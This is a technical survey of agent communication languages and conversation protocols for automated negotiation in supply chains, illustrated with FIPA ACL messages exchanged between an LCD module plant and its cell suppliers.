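# Languages and conversation models for negotiation between software agents in supply chains

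## How software agents negotiate in a supply chain

A supply chain is the network of companies that turns raw materials into finished products and brings them to customers, including suppliers of materials and parts, manufacturers, warehouses, wholesalers and retailers. These companies are linked mostly by buying and selling, and the two sides must agree on the terms of every purchase. Companies have begun to leave some of this bargaining to software. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Walmart, which uses negotiating programs from the firm Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. If the supplier also uses a program, the two programs need a common way to make, reject and accept offers so that they can reach a deal with no person in between. Since the 1990s, researchers and standards bodies have proposed several, which differ a good deal in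 how much they fix in advance.

### Why companies in a chain negotiate

Companies in a supply chain negotiate because no single owner can set one schedule for every plant and warehouse. *A negotiation-based Multi-agent System for supply chain management* gives two reasons why scheduling is the wrong model for these chains: each company has its own interests, and companies may join or leave a chain when they judge it best.

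Companies also keep information from one another. Ahn and Lee (2004), in *An agent-based dynamic information network for supply chain management*, attribute this to the limits of company information systems, partnerships that change too often, and strategy. For example, a buyer has a strategic reason to hide that it expects strong sales, because a seller who knows the buyer needs the goods badly can charge more. Liang and Xu study this case, in which the buyer knows what demand to expect, the seller does not, and the two bargain over a quantity and a payment. Sellers also keep information private, such as each factory's production capabilities in ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League*, a contest in which competitors' programs run simulated factories.

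When companies keep information to themselves, a plant far up the chain sees only the orders of its direct customers, and modest swings in what shoppers buy can grow into large swings in orders by the time they reach it. This is the bullwhip effect. Ahn and Lee want neighbouring companies to share their stock levels to dampen it, but they do not expect companies at opposite ends of a chain to share much.

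Nearly all negotiations cover price, quantity and due date. Buyers and sellers may also bargain over capacity (how much the supplier can produce), quality, and the penalty for late delivery. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001), a widely used overview of the field, notes that a negotiation can cover anything from price alone to hundreds of issues. Deals also depend on each other, since a plant that has secured glass but no electronics cannot build a display. In the ANAC league, a factory can bargain with several partners at once, and the value of each deal to the factory depends on how the others turn out.

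### A plant that needs LCD cells

Ahn and Lee's paper gives an example small enough to follow message by message. It concerns a Korean maker of LCD modules, the flat displays in mobile phones and notebook computers. A module plant adds driver chips, a backlight and other parts to an LCD cell, the glass panel that forms the picture. In the example, suppliers of glass and colour filters serve three cell plants. These supply three module plants, which sell through two wholesalers to two end markets.

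Module plant 05 needs cells and could buy them from any of several cell plants. The plant buys through an *agent*, a program that acts for a company or a person and decides for itself which messages to send. Here, the agent decides which cell plants to ask, and for what. Jennings and colleagues add that an agent should be able to react to changes around it and also act ahead of them. Xu, Mak and Brintrup (2021), in *Will bots take over the supply chain?*, distinguish agents that do real work like this from agents in simulations, which imitate companies so that researchers can study what would happen if something changed.

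Ahn and Lee give each company four agents. One estimates market demand, one plans, one handles orders and production, and one looks after the company's place in the chain, including the choice of suppliers. This last agent can look up cell plants in a yellow-pages directory. It then sends them a call for proposals, and cell plant 03 answers with a bid.

| Part of the message | Call from module plant 05 | Bid from cell plant 03 |
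|---|---|---|
| Type | call for proposals | propose |
| Receiver | cell plants 02, 03, 04 and others | module plant 05 |
| Content | LCD cells, price below 280, capacity above 40 | LCD cells, price 260, capacity 30 |
| Vocabulary | ADINS_SCM | ADINS_SCM |
| Rules of the exchange | iterated contract net | iterated contract net |

The bid is well within the price limit but far short on capacity. The module plant could reject it, lower its capacity requirement and call for bids again, or split the order among several cell plants. Ahn and Lee's method allows all three. They built a prototype but left testing the method to later work, so the example shows how such an exchange runs but isn't evidence that it saves money.

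### What the two agents have to settle

For this short exchange to work, the designers of the two agents must have agreed on the format and meaning of messages and the order in which the agents may send them. Each agent also needs a strategy for choosing its next offer, but the two sides need not agree on it.

Format is the most mechanical of these. Ahn and Lee follow the standard published by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit body in Geneva. Its specification of message structure (FIPA, 2002) lists thirteen fields and requires only one, the *performative*, which is the type of the message and names the act it performs. In the example, the module plant's message is a call for proposals (cfp) and the cell plant's is a propose. Sender, receiver and content are optional, though FIPA expects most messages to have them.

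Even small differences in naming can disrupt an exchange between programs. Ahn and Lee's printed messages identify their rules of exchange as FIPA_ITERATIVE_CONTRACT_NET, while FIPA's own identifier is fipa-iterated-contract-net. A program that looked for an exact match would not recognise the rules, and could properly reply with not-understood, the message type FIPA provides for such cases. The slip is harmless in a journal article, but between two companies it could hold up a purchase.

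A message's meaning has two layers, the first of which comes from its performative, such as propose or inform. Under FIPA's rules for this kind of bidding, once the buyer accepts a proposal, the supplier is committed to doing what it proposed. If cell plant 03 had sent the same price and capacity figures in an inform message, it would have asked the buyer to believe them without committing to anything. The 2026 ANAC league rules (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) also make every agreement between simulated factories a binding contract.

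The second layer is the meaning of the content. The 280 in the call has no currency and the 40 has no unit. "Capacity" might mean what the cell plant can make in a month, or what it has free for this customer, and a buyer who guessed wrong would order too much or too little. Agents get such meanings from an *ontology*, a shared, machine-readable vocabulary for products, prices, dates and other subjects of the messages. FIPA's message format has a field for the ontology's name, but FIPA does not supply an ontology for LCD cells. Ahn and Lee fill the field with a name taken from their own system, ADINS. Any cell plant that wished to bid would have to know that vocabulary too, a burden on newcomers to the chain that a standard message format does little to reduce.

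The call, the bid and the messages that follow make up a *conversation*, a series of related messages between agents about one matter, here one purchase of cells. An *interaction protocol* is a published pattern of which message may follow which in a conversation. The best known is the contract net, in which a buyer calls for proposals, suppliers bid, and the buyer accepts or rejects. In FIPA's version, the call carries a deadline, since without one the buyer could wait forever for a supplier that never answers. Each supplier sends a propose or a refuse. The buyer rejects late bids automatically, compares the rest, and sends each bidder an accept-proposal or a reject-proposal. A winning supplier reports back when the work is done, or sends a failure message. The plain contract net stops after one round of bids. The LCD plants use the iterated version, which lets the buyer issue a revised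 call, so module plant 05 can lower its demand for capacity and try again.

Greaves, Holmback and Bradshaw, three researchers at Boeing, argue in *What Is a Conversation Policy?* that agents need such patterns even when they share a format and a vocabulary. They point out that a rich message language offers several ways to reach the same goal, and that the same message can serve several goals, so the receiver cannot reliably work out what the sender is after. Cell plant 03's offer of 30 might be all it can make, an opening position, or a hint that more is available at a better price. People sort this out from context and experience, but the agents of the time could not, so their designers had to narrow the possibilities beforehand.

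Greaves and colleagues call such narrowing *conversation policy*, meaning the rules an agent follows about what it may send at each point of a conversation. An interaction protocol lays down a whole pattern, whereas a single policy may cover one small matter, for example that a conversation about an offer ends when somebody accepts, rejects or withdraws it. Greaves and colleagues observe that a supplier might want to ask, before bidding, how the buyer will pay or whether a partial bid is acceptable. Cell plant 03, with 30 to offer against a demand for more than 40, has reason to ask whether a partial bid is acceptable, but FIPA's contract net has no step for the question. The plant can only propose, refuse, or report that it did not understand.

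FIPA describes its protocols as patterns for simple interactions that will almost certainly need elaboration, and it does not address practical problems such as the effects of cancelling an action already under way. Yet it also warns developers that using its message language with no protocol at all is "an extremely ambitious undertaking". The standards cover format almost completely and define the meaning of message types, but they leave the vocabulary of each trade to others and offer only optional starting points for the order of messages.

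The languages and conversation models do not prescribe a negotiating strategy, because a supplier that followed a published standard strategy would reveal its lowest price to anyone who could run the same calculation. Jennings and colleagues describe negotiation as a search through a space of possible agreements, in which each side has a region it would accept. Here the two dimensions are price and capacity, and module plant 05 has announced that it would accept a price below 280 and a capacity above 40. Cell plant 03's bid lies outside that region. The buyer does not know the limits of the cell plant's own region, and the cell plant has good reason to keep them private. Ahn and Lee describe how the buyer compares bids, using a technique that weighs capacity and price together, but they leave the question of how each agent should bid to later research.

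The rules of a conversation, however, strongly affect how much strategy matters. Jennings and colleagues note that if an agent may only accept or reject, the other side learns nothing about why an offer failed and must guess what to offer next. A counter-proposal gives it more information, as does a criticism of one particular term ("the price is fine, the date is too late"). Under some auction rules, an agent can do no better than bid up to the true value it puts on the goods, so a more elaborate strategy doesn't help.

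*Language models* change this division of labour. A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and can read and write ordinary language. If one ran cell plant 03's agent, it could bid in a sentence or two, offering 30 now at 260 and perhaps another 15 next month if the buyer commits today. The messages in the example have no field for an offer like that. The same model would interpret the buyer's reply and choose the next offer, so one system would handle meaning, order and strategy. It is unclear which sentences in such an exchange, if any, would bind the company.

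### Where the views part

KQML and FIPA ACL are general message standards for agents of every kind, but other researchers have written conversation models specifically for supply chains. Ahn, Lee and Park (2003), in *A flexible agent system for change adaptation in supply chains*, let agents pass new conversation policies to each other when products or trading partners change. Another school focuses less on the order of messages and more on commitments, which are publicly recorded promises by one agent to another. The newest approach connects language models through open protocols such as A2A, which *AutoMARS* (2026) lists among the ways to get agents to work together. These views differ on whether free conversation produces better deals than structured offers, in which an agent can only fill in set fields such as quantity and payment. Liang and Xu tested language models both ways. The views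 also differ on whether language is what has kept agents out of supply chains. *Helicase* (2026) lists the use of natural language among the things now lowering the old barriers, while the reasons Xu and colleagues collected for slow adoption include a lack of trust in AI, which better language may or may not fix.

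## Standard message types in KQML and FIPA ACL

The oldest answer to the problem of module plant 05 and its suppliers is a common language for messages. Companies build their agents in different ways and do not show each other the code. The designers of the first message standards argued that such agents can still deal with each other if they share a small set of message types with exact meanings. An *agent communication language* is a standard that sets the format of messages, their types and the meaning of each type. Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999), in *Agent Communication Languages*, compare agents with people, for whom a language that only one speaker understands is of little use. They argue that a shared language lets agents work together and still hide their internal workings.

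Programs could already exchange information in other ways, such as remote procedure calls, in which one program runs a named procedure inside another. To buy cells that way, the module plant's programmers would have to know the procedures each cell plant's system offers and the inputs each one takes. A message in an agent communication language describes what the sender wants, such as cells at a price below 280, and the receiver works out how to provide it.

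### Messages as acts

KQML and FIPA ACL take their idea of a message type from the philosophy of language. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin pointed out that people often use sentences to do things rather than to describe them. A seller who says "I promise to deliver on Friday" makes a promise by saying so. Austin called such sentences performatives. John Searle developed the idea into a general theory in *Speech Acts* (1969), which separates the content of an utterance from the act that the speaker performs with it. For example, predicting that a supplier will deliver on Friday, ordering it to do so and asking whether it will are different acts with the same content.

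Because the message type is separate from the content, a program can read the type and know what sort of reply is expected before it interprets the content. Strictly speaking, the word *performative* does not fit every message type. Labrou and colleagues report Philip Cohen's objection that a true performative succeeds merely because the speaker utters it, but sending is not enough to make every kind of message succeed. They kept the word for historical reasons. FIPA prefers the equivalent term "communicative act".

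### KQML

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) was the first agent communication language to find users beyond its own developers. It came from the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a research programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started around 1990. Labrou and Finin's *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* describes how the programme treated every piece of software as a store of knowledge that exchanges statements with other stores. Its researchers used a different language for each part of the exchange. KQML marks the sender's attitude to a statement (asserting it, asking about it), the Knowledge Interchange Format expresses the statement, and Ontolingua defines the vocabulary. They meant the parts to be independent, so that two companies could change how they write statements without changing the message types.

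The standard KQML example is a question about a share price. An agent sends a program called stock-server an ask-one message with the content (PRICE IBM ?price), where ?price is the unknown. The program answers with a tell message that has the same content, but with a number in place of the unknown. The software that handles KQML ignores the content of a message, except to find where it ends. It can therefore pass on messages about shares, plums or LCD cells, but it can't detect that a price is missing.

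KQML had only an informal description for its first few years, and Labrou and Finin later formally defined its message types. By their definition, an agent may send a tell message only if it believes the statement and knows that the receiver wants to know about it. Taken literally, this rule would stop a cell plant from announcing spare capacity to a buyer that had not asked. Labrou and colleagues suggest adding a proactive-tell type that drops the second condition.

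Adding message types in this way was normal practice, and KQML's designers allowed it as long as the agents using a new type agreed on its meaning. This helped researchers experiment but worked against KQML's original purpose. By 1999, different implementations generally could not exchange messages with each other. Labrou and colleagues blame the lack of incentive for research groups to connect their systems to each other's, and also note that no official body had fixed a single version of the language.

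### FIPA ACL and the LCD messages

FIPA set out to be that official body. Its early members included British Telecom, Siemens and NEC, and it published the first version of its agent communication language, FIPA ACL, in 1997. The syntax is almost the same as KQML's, because FIPA dropped its earlier syntax to make it easier for KQML users to switch. However, the formal definitions differ, and Labrou and colleagues conclude that no exact translation exists between the two sets of message types.

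FIPA (2002) defines twenty-two message types in its library of communicative acts. Four of them are basic (inform, request, confirm and disconfirm), and FIPA builds the other eighteen from these. An agent need only support not-understood, but it must follow FIPA's definition of any standard type it uses.

Ahn and Lee wrote their two LCD messages in FIPA ACL. The table lists the parts of the module plant's call, with the values as Ahn and Lee print them.

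| Field | What it holds | Value in the call |
|---|---|---|
| performative | the type of the message | cftp |
| sender | the agent that performs the act | LCD_module_plant_05 |
| receiver | one agent or a set of agents | cell plants 02, 03, 04 and others |
| content | what the act is about | sale of LCD cells, price < 280, capacity > 40 |
| language | the formal language of the content | FIPA_SEMANTIC_LANGUAGE |
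| ontology | the vocabulary of the content | ADINS_SCM |
| protocol | the interaction protocol in use | FIPA_ITERATIVE_CONTRACT_NET |
| conversation-id | a label for the whole conversation | absent |
| reply-by | the latest time for a reply | absent |

The first row contains a misprint, since FIPA's name for a call for proposals is cfp. The missing conversation-id matters more. FIPA requires the agent that starts a protocol to give the conversation a unique identifier, and requires every reply to repeat it. Without one, a cell plant that received two calls from the module plant on the same day, for different products, would have to guess which call a later acceptance belonged to. The missing reply-by field leaves the buyer with no stated deadline for bids.

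The content of a cfp has two parts, an action and an expression with an unknown. In Ahn and Lee's example, the action is the sale of LCD cells, and the expression describes any x that is an LCD cell with a price below 280 and a capacity above 40. FIPA's formal definition covers only calls with a single unknown, though FIPA notes that real negotiations may involve several terms, whole demand curves or free-form replies. Ahn and Lee fit two terms into one unknown by letting x stand for the cell, which has both a price and a capacity.

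Cell plant 03's bid, with a price of 260 and a capacity of 30, falls short of the capacity of 40 that the buyer asked for, but it is still a valid message. FIPA gives a similar example, in which an agent calls for proposals for a train journey from Frankfurt to Munich. A seat on the 10.45 express is a compatible proposal and a flight is an incompatible one, but FIPA classes both as proposals. The message standard governs the form of a bid and the act it performs, so the buyer's own program has to check whether the bid meets the request.

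FIPA is not quite consistent about this. Its text on the iterated contract net describes the agents that send proposals as "willing and able" to do the task under the proposed conditions. On that reading, cell plant 03 should have sent a refuse. A refuse carries a reason, so the plant could still have explained that it had only 30 to offer, but FIPA does not guarantee that the receiver will understand the reason. A short bid serves the buyer better because it puts the two figures in a form the buyer's program can already read and compare.

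### What a message means

FIPA defines the meaning of a message type by two conditions. The *feasibility precondition* (FP) must be true of the sender before it may send the message. The *rational effect* (RE) is what the sender can hope to achieve by sending it. If agent i informs agent j of a statement φ, the definition is as follows.

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  FP:  B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
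  RE:  B_j φ
```

B_i φ means that agent i believes φ. Bif_j φ means that j believes φ is true or believes φ is false, and Uif_j φ means that j is unsure but thinks one of the two more likely. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". Agent i may inform j of φ only if i believes φ and does not believe that j already has a view on it. The intended effect is that j comes to believe φ.

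Suppose cell plant 03 wants module plant 05 to know that it can supply 30. If the cell plant believes this figure and has no reason to think the buyer has an opinion about it, it may send an inform. If it thinks the buyer already suspects the figure is right but is not certain, it should send a confirm. If it thinks the buyer wrongly expects 50, it should send a disconfirm, with the buyer's mistaken belief as the content. FIPA wrote the preconditions so that only one of the three types fits a given situation.

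Belief is a technical term in FIPA's model. FIPA states that developers do not have to build agents in any particular way to use the model, and that even a simple Java program can hold its goals and intentions implicitly, in the way its programmers wrote it. A purchasing agent's belief about stock might just be a number in a database.

The rational effect is also not guaranteed. An agent that receives an inform may conclude that the sender believes the statement and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver believes it depends on how much it trusts the sender.

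FIPA defines most bargaining messages as special cases of inform. Its definition of propose follows, where I means "intends" and Done(action, φ) means that the action takes place with the condition φ true beforehand.

```
<i, propose(j, <i, act>, φ)>  ≡
  <i, inform(j, I_j Done(<i, act>, φ)  ⇒  I_i Done(<i, act>, φ))>
```

In a proposal, the seller informs the buyer that it will intend the sale on these terms if the buyer comes to intend it. An accept-proposal is an inform in which the buyer states that it does intend the sale. After both messages, if both sides are sincere, both intend the sale. A call for proposals is a question, which FIPA treats as a request to be informed. The buyer asks for which x the seller would intend to sell if the buyer intended to buy. A rejection is an inform that the buyer does not intend the sale, with a reason attached. A whole negotiation over LCD cells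 therefore consists of requests and statements about what each side believes and intends.

These definitions allow a cautious opening offer but not a lie about capacity. Suppose cell plant 03 could supply 60. Its proposal to sell 30 would still be sincere, because the plant really would sell 30 on those terms. If it sent an inform that it could supply no more than 30, it would break FIPA's precondition. FIPA acknowledges that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but places such cases outside its scope. It also leaves to a future extension the case of an agent that bids one price while prepared to accept another, as most opening bidders are.

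FIPA defines an intention as a goal that an agent keeps until it believes that it has reached the goal or cannot reach it. An intention therefore commits the agent only to itself, and the formula for propose does not mention any obligation to the buyer. That obligation comes from the text of the contract net protocol, under which a proposal binds the supplier once the buyer accepts it. By its formula alone, a propose sent outside any protocol would only report a conditional intention.

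FIPA also admits that it has not solved the problem of testing whether a program conforms to the formal model. The objection that outsiders cannot check an agent's beliefs later led other researchers to define messages by public commitments instead. Labrou and colleagues expected most programmers to rely on their intuitive understanding of words like inform and propose, whatever the formulas required. If they were right, two companies that both claim to follow FIPA ACL certainly share the format and the names of the message types, but they share the exact meanings only as far as their programmers read the definitions alike.

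### The contract net, round by round

The interaction protocol that the LCD plants use is older than either language. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, devised it to assign tasks among the computers of a single problem-solving system, and demonstrated it on a distributed sensing problem. Computers with tasks to assign negotiate with computers that may be able to carry them out. FIPA adopted the pattern and added rejection and confirmation messages. The buyer is the initiator, and the suppliers are the participants.

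In FIPA's version, module plant 05 sends its cfp with the deadline for bids in the reply-by field. Each cell plant answers with a propose or a refuse, or with not-understood if it cannot interpret the call. After the deadline, the module plant may accept one proposal, several or none, and it rejects any later bid, giving lateness as the reason. Each chosen plant then either reports that it has finished, with or without details of the result, or sends a failure message.

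In the iterated contract net, the buyer may hold another round after the deadline instead of closing the deal. It sends a revised call to some of the bidders and rejects the rest, and the remaining bidders then bid again. The process ends when the buyer accepts one or more bids, when it rejects them all without issuing a new call, or when every supplier refuses to bid. FIPA sets no limit on the number of rounds.

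The reply-by field gives the time by which the sender wants the next message, not the time by which the whole conversation must end. FIPA defines this time by the sender's clock, so if the clocks of two companies differ by a few minutes, a bid can be on time by the seller's clock but late by the buyer's.

An agent may send a not-understood message at any point, and FIPA says that the message may end the whole protocol and may cancel any commitments made so far. With many bidders, one cell plant that failed to understand a message could end the auction for all the others, so FIPA advises the buyer to judge each response separately. FIPA's use of "may" also leaves open whether a deal survives if one side sends not-understood after the other has accepted, so developers have to settle this between them.

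Ahn and Lee call their version an iterative relaxation contract net. Their buyer agent moves from the state of having sent a call to the state of holding proposals. It can then accept, reject or send a second call, which returns it to the first state. With each new call, the buyer relaxes its constraints a little and the suppliers revise their bids. If module plant 05 lowered its requested capacity from 40 to 25, cell plant 03's original bid of 30 would qualify.

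The buyer decides which bids are worth having at any stage by using data envelopment analysis, which scores each supplier against the best mixture of the other suppliers. Ahn and Lee illustrate it with seven made-up suppliers. The price advantage is the maximum price minus the supplier's price, so higher numbers are better in both columns.

| Supplier | Capacity | Price advantage | Efficiency score |
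|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 53 | 40 | 100% |
| S2 | 62 | 20 | 82% |
| S3 | 31 | 30 | 70% |
| S4 | 41 | 40 | 94% |
| S5 | 20 | 50 | 100% |
| S6 | 80 | 20 | 100% |
| S7 | 70 | 30 | 100% |

S2 shows how the score works. A mixture of 0.46 of S6 and 0.36 of S7 has a capacity of 62 and a price advantage of 20, exactly what S2 offers. The weights add up to 0.82, so the mixture matches S2 with only 82% of a supplier. No mixture can match S1, S5, S6 or S7 with less than a whole supplier. These four form what Ahn and Lee call the efficiency frontier, and the buyer looks for a point where the frontier meets the buyer's constraints.

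If a buyer wants a capacity of at least 60 and a price advantage of at least 35, none of these seven suppliers meets both demands. The buyer can lower the required price advantage to 30 in the next round, so that S7 qualifies. Alternatively, it can treat a combination of efficient suppliers as one "virtual" supplier and divide the order between them. Half of S1 and half of S7 gives a capacity of 61.5 and a price advantage of 35, which meets the original demands.

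Averaging makes sense for prices but less for capacities. If two cell plants each offer 30, their average is 30, so by Ahn and Lee's formula the pair would never satisfy a buyer who needs more than 40, even though together they could make 60. The formula suits qualities that each supplier affects in proportion to its share of the order, but the buyer in the LCD example presumably means the suppliers' combined capacity.

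The relaxation also has a strategic drawback. FIPA describes further rounds as a way to get better bids, whereas Ahn and Lee's buyer uses them to lower its own demands. A supplier that has seen this buyer before can expect the next call to be easier to meet and may wait rather than improve its offer. The contract net protocol does not prevent this because it fixes the order of messages but does not regulate the concessions each side makes.

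### What the standards leave to the programmer

FIPA published its library of interaction protocols a year before the final standards. According to FIPA (2001), agents that understand the meanings of messages and plan their own side of a conversation can produce sensible sequences of messages without a script, but this puts a heavy burden on the agent. A much simpler agent can hold a useful conversation by following a sequence written in advance, so the library specifies such sequences. Agents do not have to support any of the standard protocols and may use their own under other names, but an agent that names a standard protocol must follow it.

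Two agents that follow this rule may still fail to work together. FIPA says that following its protocols "does not necessarily ensure interoperability", because they leave out problems such as lost messages and messages that arrive in the wrong order. The 2002 versions add a cancellation procedure, which only the initiator can start. If module plant 05 no longer wants the cells it has ordered, it sends a cancel message, and the cell plant replies either that the conversation is over or that the cancellation has failed. FIPA still leaves the effects of cancellation for others to define, including who pays for half-finished cells.

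Programmers therefore fill the gaps in code. JADE, a Java toolkit for building agents, includes a ready-made component, *ContractNetInitiator*, for the buyer's side of both the contract net and its iterated form. The component has a separate routine for any message that carries the right conversation-id but breaks the protocol. The programmer decides what this routine does, so two companies that use the same toolkit may well handle such messages differently.

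Combining protocols is more difficult. A module plant needs driver chips and a backlight for every cell, and wants to buy the cells only if it can get the other parts. It can run one contract net for each part, but FIPA's thirteen message fields include none for recording that one conversation depends on another. Developers may add their own fields, with names beginning with "X-", but FIPA does not define what these mean. The closest feature in the standard is the option to attach a condition to an accept-proposal, so the module plant could accept the cells subject to finding backlights. The two companies would still need to agree on how long the offer stays open and how the cell plant learns that the condition has been met.

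FIPA nests one protocol inside another in its brokering and recruiting protocols, and the brokering protocol shows why nesting needs care. In this protocol, one agent asks a broker to find suitable partners and pass a message on to them. For example, a module plant might ask a trading house to find cell plants. The broker's conversation with each cell plant then runs inside its conversation with the module plant. If one cell plant sends a failure message and the broker simply forwards it, the module plant will take it to mean that the brokering itself has failed, and the outer conversation will end while other cell plants are still bidding. FIPA warns brokers to avoid this. In its specifications of simpler protocols, such as the contract net, it states that it does not address nesting.

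The standards also provide no way to change protocols midway. Suppose module plant 05 opens an iterated contract net, finds cell plant 03's price attractive, and now wants to bargain with it alone over a delivery in two parts. The iterated contract net lets the buyer revise its call, but it has no step in which a supplier makes a counter-demand. The module plant could break off and open a new conversation under another protocol, if both agents support one that fits. FIPA ACL has no message type designed for proposing a change of protocol. It also lacks some other message types that negotiators need, a gap that later designers tried to fill.

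Poslad (2007), in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, attributes part of the difficulty to how FIPA wrote its standards. FIPA defined the message types in formal logic, the protocols in diagrams that a machine cannot interpret, and the message structure as plain syntax, with no single model to connect the three. As a result, a program cannot automatically check that a question contains an unknown for the answer to fill. An agent also cannot learn a new protocol from FIPA's library, because a person has to read the diagram and write the code. A single rich model of the whole message could address these problems, but Poslad argues that it would make messages slower to process and limit the kinds of reasoning that agents could apply to them.

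### Vocabularies for trading

Programmers must also agree on the ontology. In FIPA's example of a cfp, one agent asks another to propose a price for selling 50 boxes of plums, and the second proposes to sell them for $5. The content of the messages gives only the product plum, the quantity 50 and the price 5. The boxes and dollars appear only in FIPA's English explanation. A program can learn these units only from the ontology that the messages name, fruit-market, and FIPA does not supply that ontology.

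Poslad notes that FIPA did not specify how to write an ontology down. Labrou and colleagues describe an ontology as a set of terms with definitions and rules that relate them. An ontology for LCD cells might state that a price is in US dollars per panel and that capacity means the number of panels a plant can deliver to one customer in a month. It might also state that every LCD cell is a display component, so that a plant searching for display components would find LCD cells. Ahn and Lee's ADINS_SCM would have to contain entries like these.

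In the mid-2000s several researchers looked to the web for a remedy. In *Agents in e-supply chains*, Rahul Singh, Salam and Iyer (2005) proposed an architecture for online marketplaces run by information intermediaries. Agents in these marketplaces help companies find partners and make supply and demand visible along a chain of such marketplaces. *The Semantic E-Business Vision* (2005), by the same researchers, describes the role of vocabulary. It builds on Tim Berners-Lee's plan for a Semantic Web, whose pages include meanings that programs can process. Ontologies would supply a standard, shared vocabulary, structured collections of information would come with rules for drawing conclusions from them, and agents would interpret and exchange the results.

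A published ontology would be easier for newcomers to use than a private vocabulary such as ADINS_SCM. A cell plant's agent that had never dealt with module plant 05 could look up the definition of "capacity", and the ontology's rules might let it match the term to the equivalent in its own system. The plant's programmers would then not need to meet with every new customer.

Publishing an ontology doesn't make companies adopt it, though. Singh and his co-authors wrote that much work was still needed to understand how companies could capture and share the concepts behind business processes that run across several firms. Two display makers may count capacity differently because they plan production differently, and a shared definition would require at least one of them to change how it records capacity.

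The message standards offer little help when agents use different vocabularies. FIPA's example of a not-understood message is an agent's reply that it does not know the ontology named in a question. The sender then knows why its message failed, but FIPA defines no protocol for the two agents to find a vocabulary they share, so the purchase waits until someone at one of the companies resolves the mismatch.

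## Conversation models built for supply chain negotiation

FIPA's standards define each message type separately and offer sample sequences that developers may use or ignore. When module plant 05 sends a call for proposals, it expects bids or refusals and will interpret cell plant 03's next message in that light, but the call doesn't record this expectation. Cost, Chen and colleagues argue in *Modeling Agent Conversations with Colored Petri Nets* that the unit of communication between agents should be the conversation rather than the message. On this view, the designer writes the whole conversation as a formal model, which a program can run and an analyst can check for faults before any company depends on it.

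Many KQML systems handled each message separately. Cost's *The Jackal Agent Communication Infrastructure* describes their usual design, a message handler that chooses an action based on the incoming message's type. This can be enough for a simple agent, but it soon becomes inadequate for a purchasing agent. When module plant 05 sends an accept-proposal, the right action depends on whether cell plant 03 still has its offer open or has since sold the cells elsewhere. The handler would need to know what the two agents have already sent each other, which the message type does not include.

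### COOL and its state machines

In 1995, Mihai Barbuceanu and Mark Fox of the University of Toronto presented the Coordination Language (COOL), an early conversation model used mainly for supply chains. In *The design of a coordination language for multi-agent systems*, they describe coordinating individual agents as a major challenge for systems that span networks of people and organisations. COOL uses KQML for the individual messages and adds a layer that governs their order.

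COOL represents a conversation as a *finite-state machine*, a model that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states and moves to another when a particular event happens. For the module plant's side of a purchase, the states might be "waiting for bids", "choosing" and "closed". In the University of Toronto's description, the programmer writes a conversation plan, made up of states and transitions, for each kind of situation. Conversation rules control the transitions. Each rule gives a pattern for the message that triggers it, a pattern for the response, and the decisions the agent makes in between.

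A rule for the module plant might work as follows. If the plant's agent is waiting for bids and a proposal for LCD cells arrives, the agent passes the price and capacity to the planning system, then sends an accept-proposal or a reject-proposal and moves to the "closed" state. The planning system can be software the company already owns, and it doesn't need to handle KQML messages to evaluate the bid.

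COOL also has error recovery rules, for messages that do not fit the plan, and continuation rules, which help an agent with several open conversations decide which to take up next. Conversations can nest, so a module plant that wants cells only if it can find backlights could open the backlight purchase inside the cell purchase and return to the cells when it has an answer. The cell plant sees only a delay, though, unless its own plan has a state for waiting.

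Fox, Barbuceanu and Teigen later used this kind of conversational coordination in *Agent-Oriented Supply-Chain Management* (2000), where agents ran simulated supply chains and had to manage disturbances caused by random events.

One drawback of COOL is that two companies need different machines for the same conversation, because each transition stands for sending a message, receiving one, or both. The buyer's machine contains "send a call for proposals" where the seller's contains "receive a call for proposals". If one company edits its machine, the other has to make the matching change. Cost prefers to separate the recognition of messages from the actions that follow, so that one description could serve every participant.

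State machines are also poorly suited to concurrent conversations. Suppose module plant 05 is dealing with seven cell plants, and each conversation can be in any of three states. A single machine for the whole purchase would need up to 3⁷, or 2,187, states. The plant can instead run seven small machines, one for each supplier, but none of them can then express a rule such as "accept only one of these bids". Cost and colleagues consider state machines good enough for simple sequences but inadequate for this sort of concurrency. Lillis and Collier (2015), in *Augmenting Agent Platforms to Facilitate Conversation Reasoning*, still chose them for their system, ACRE. They start a new copy of the machine for each conversation, label it with an identifier, and leave the agent to reason about how its conversations relate.

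### Message types derived from a protocol

Ye Chen and colleagues at the University of Maryland Baltimore County and the University of North Carolina applied the idea to bargaining between independent companies. The system in their 1999 paper, *A negotiation-based Multi-agent System for supply chain management*, has no central planner. Directory programs, which they call information agents, keep lists of who buys and sells what. When a customer's order comes in, a buyer's agent looks up sellers and bargains with them, the sellers look for manufacturers, and so on up to the suppliers of materials. These separate deals form the supply chain for that order.

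Chen and colleagues found that KQML had no performatives for negotiation. FIPA ACL had four (cfp, propose, accept-proposal and reject-proposal), but none for negotiation through a third party such as an auctioneer. The researchers therefore had to decide which performatives to add.

Chen and colleagues derive their message types from negotiation protocols. A supply chain needs only a few of these protocols, and for each one the designer can work out which replies make sense after each message. This produces a small set of types, and the designer can model the protocol to check that the set is sufficient. An earlier extension of KQML had tried to list everything that agents might do while negotiating. Chen and colleagues object that a list drawn up without knowing the setting will always be incomplete, and that it will include many message types that supply chain agents never use but would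 still have to understand.

This seems right, but the set is sufficient only for the protocols the designer had in mind. A company that wants to bargain in a new way needs a new protocol and possibly new message types. Chen and colleagues allow the following replies in bargaining between two agents.

| Incoming message | Allowed replies |
|---|---|
| cfp | proposal, terminate, or none |
| proposal | accept-proposal, reject-proposal, terminate, or none |
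| accept-proposal | terminate, or none |
| reject-proposal | terminate, or none |
| terminate | none |

"Proposal" here is FIPA's propose under a slightly different name. The new message is terminate, which ends the negotiation without explanation. An agent may also ignore any message, so the sender has to handle getting no reply. This is convenient for a supplier that has no interest in an order, but the buyer can't tell whether the supplier is uninterested or slow, or whether the message got lost.

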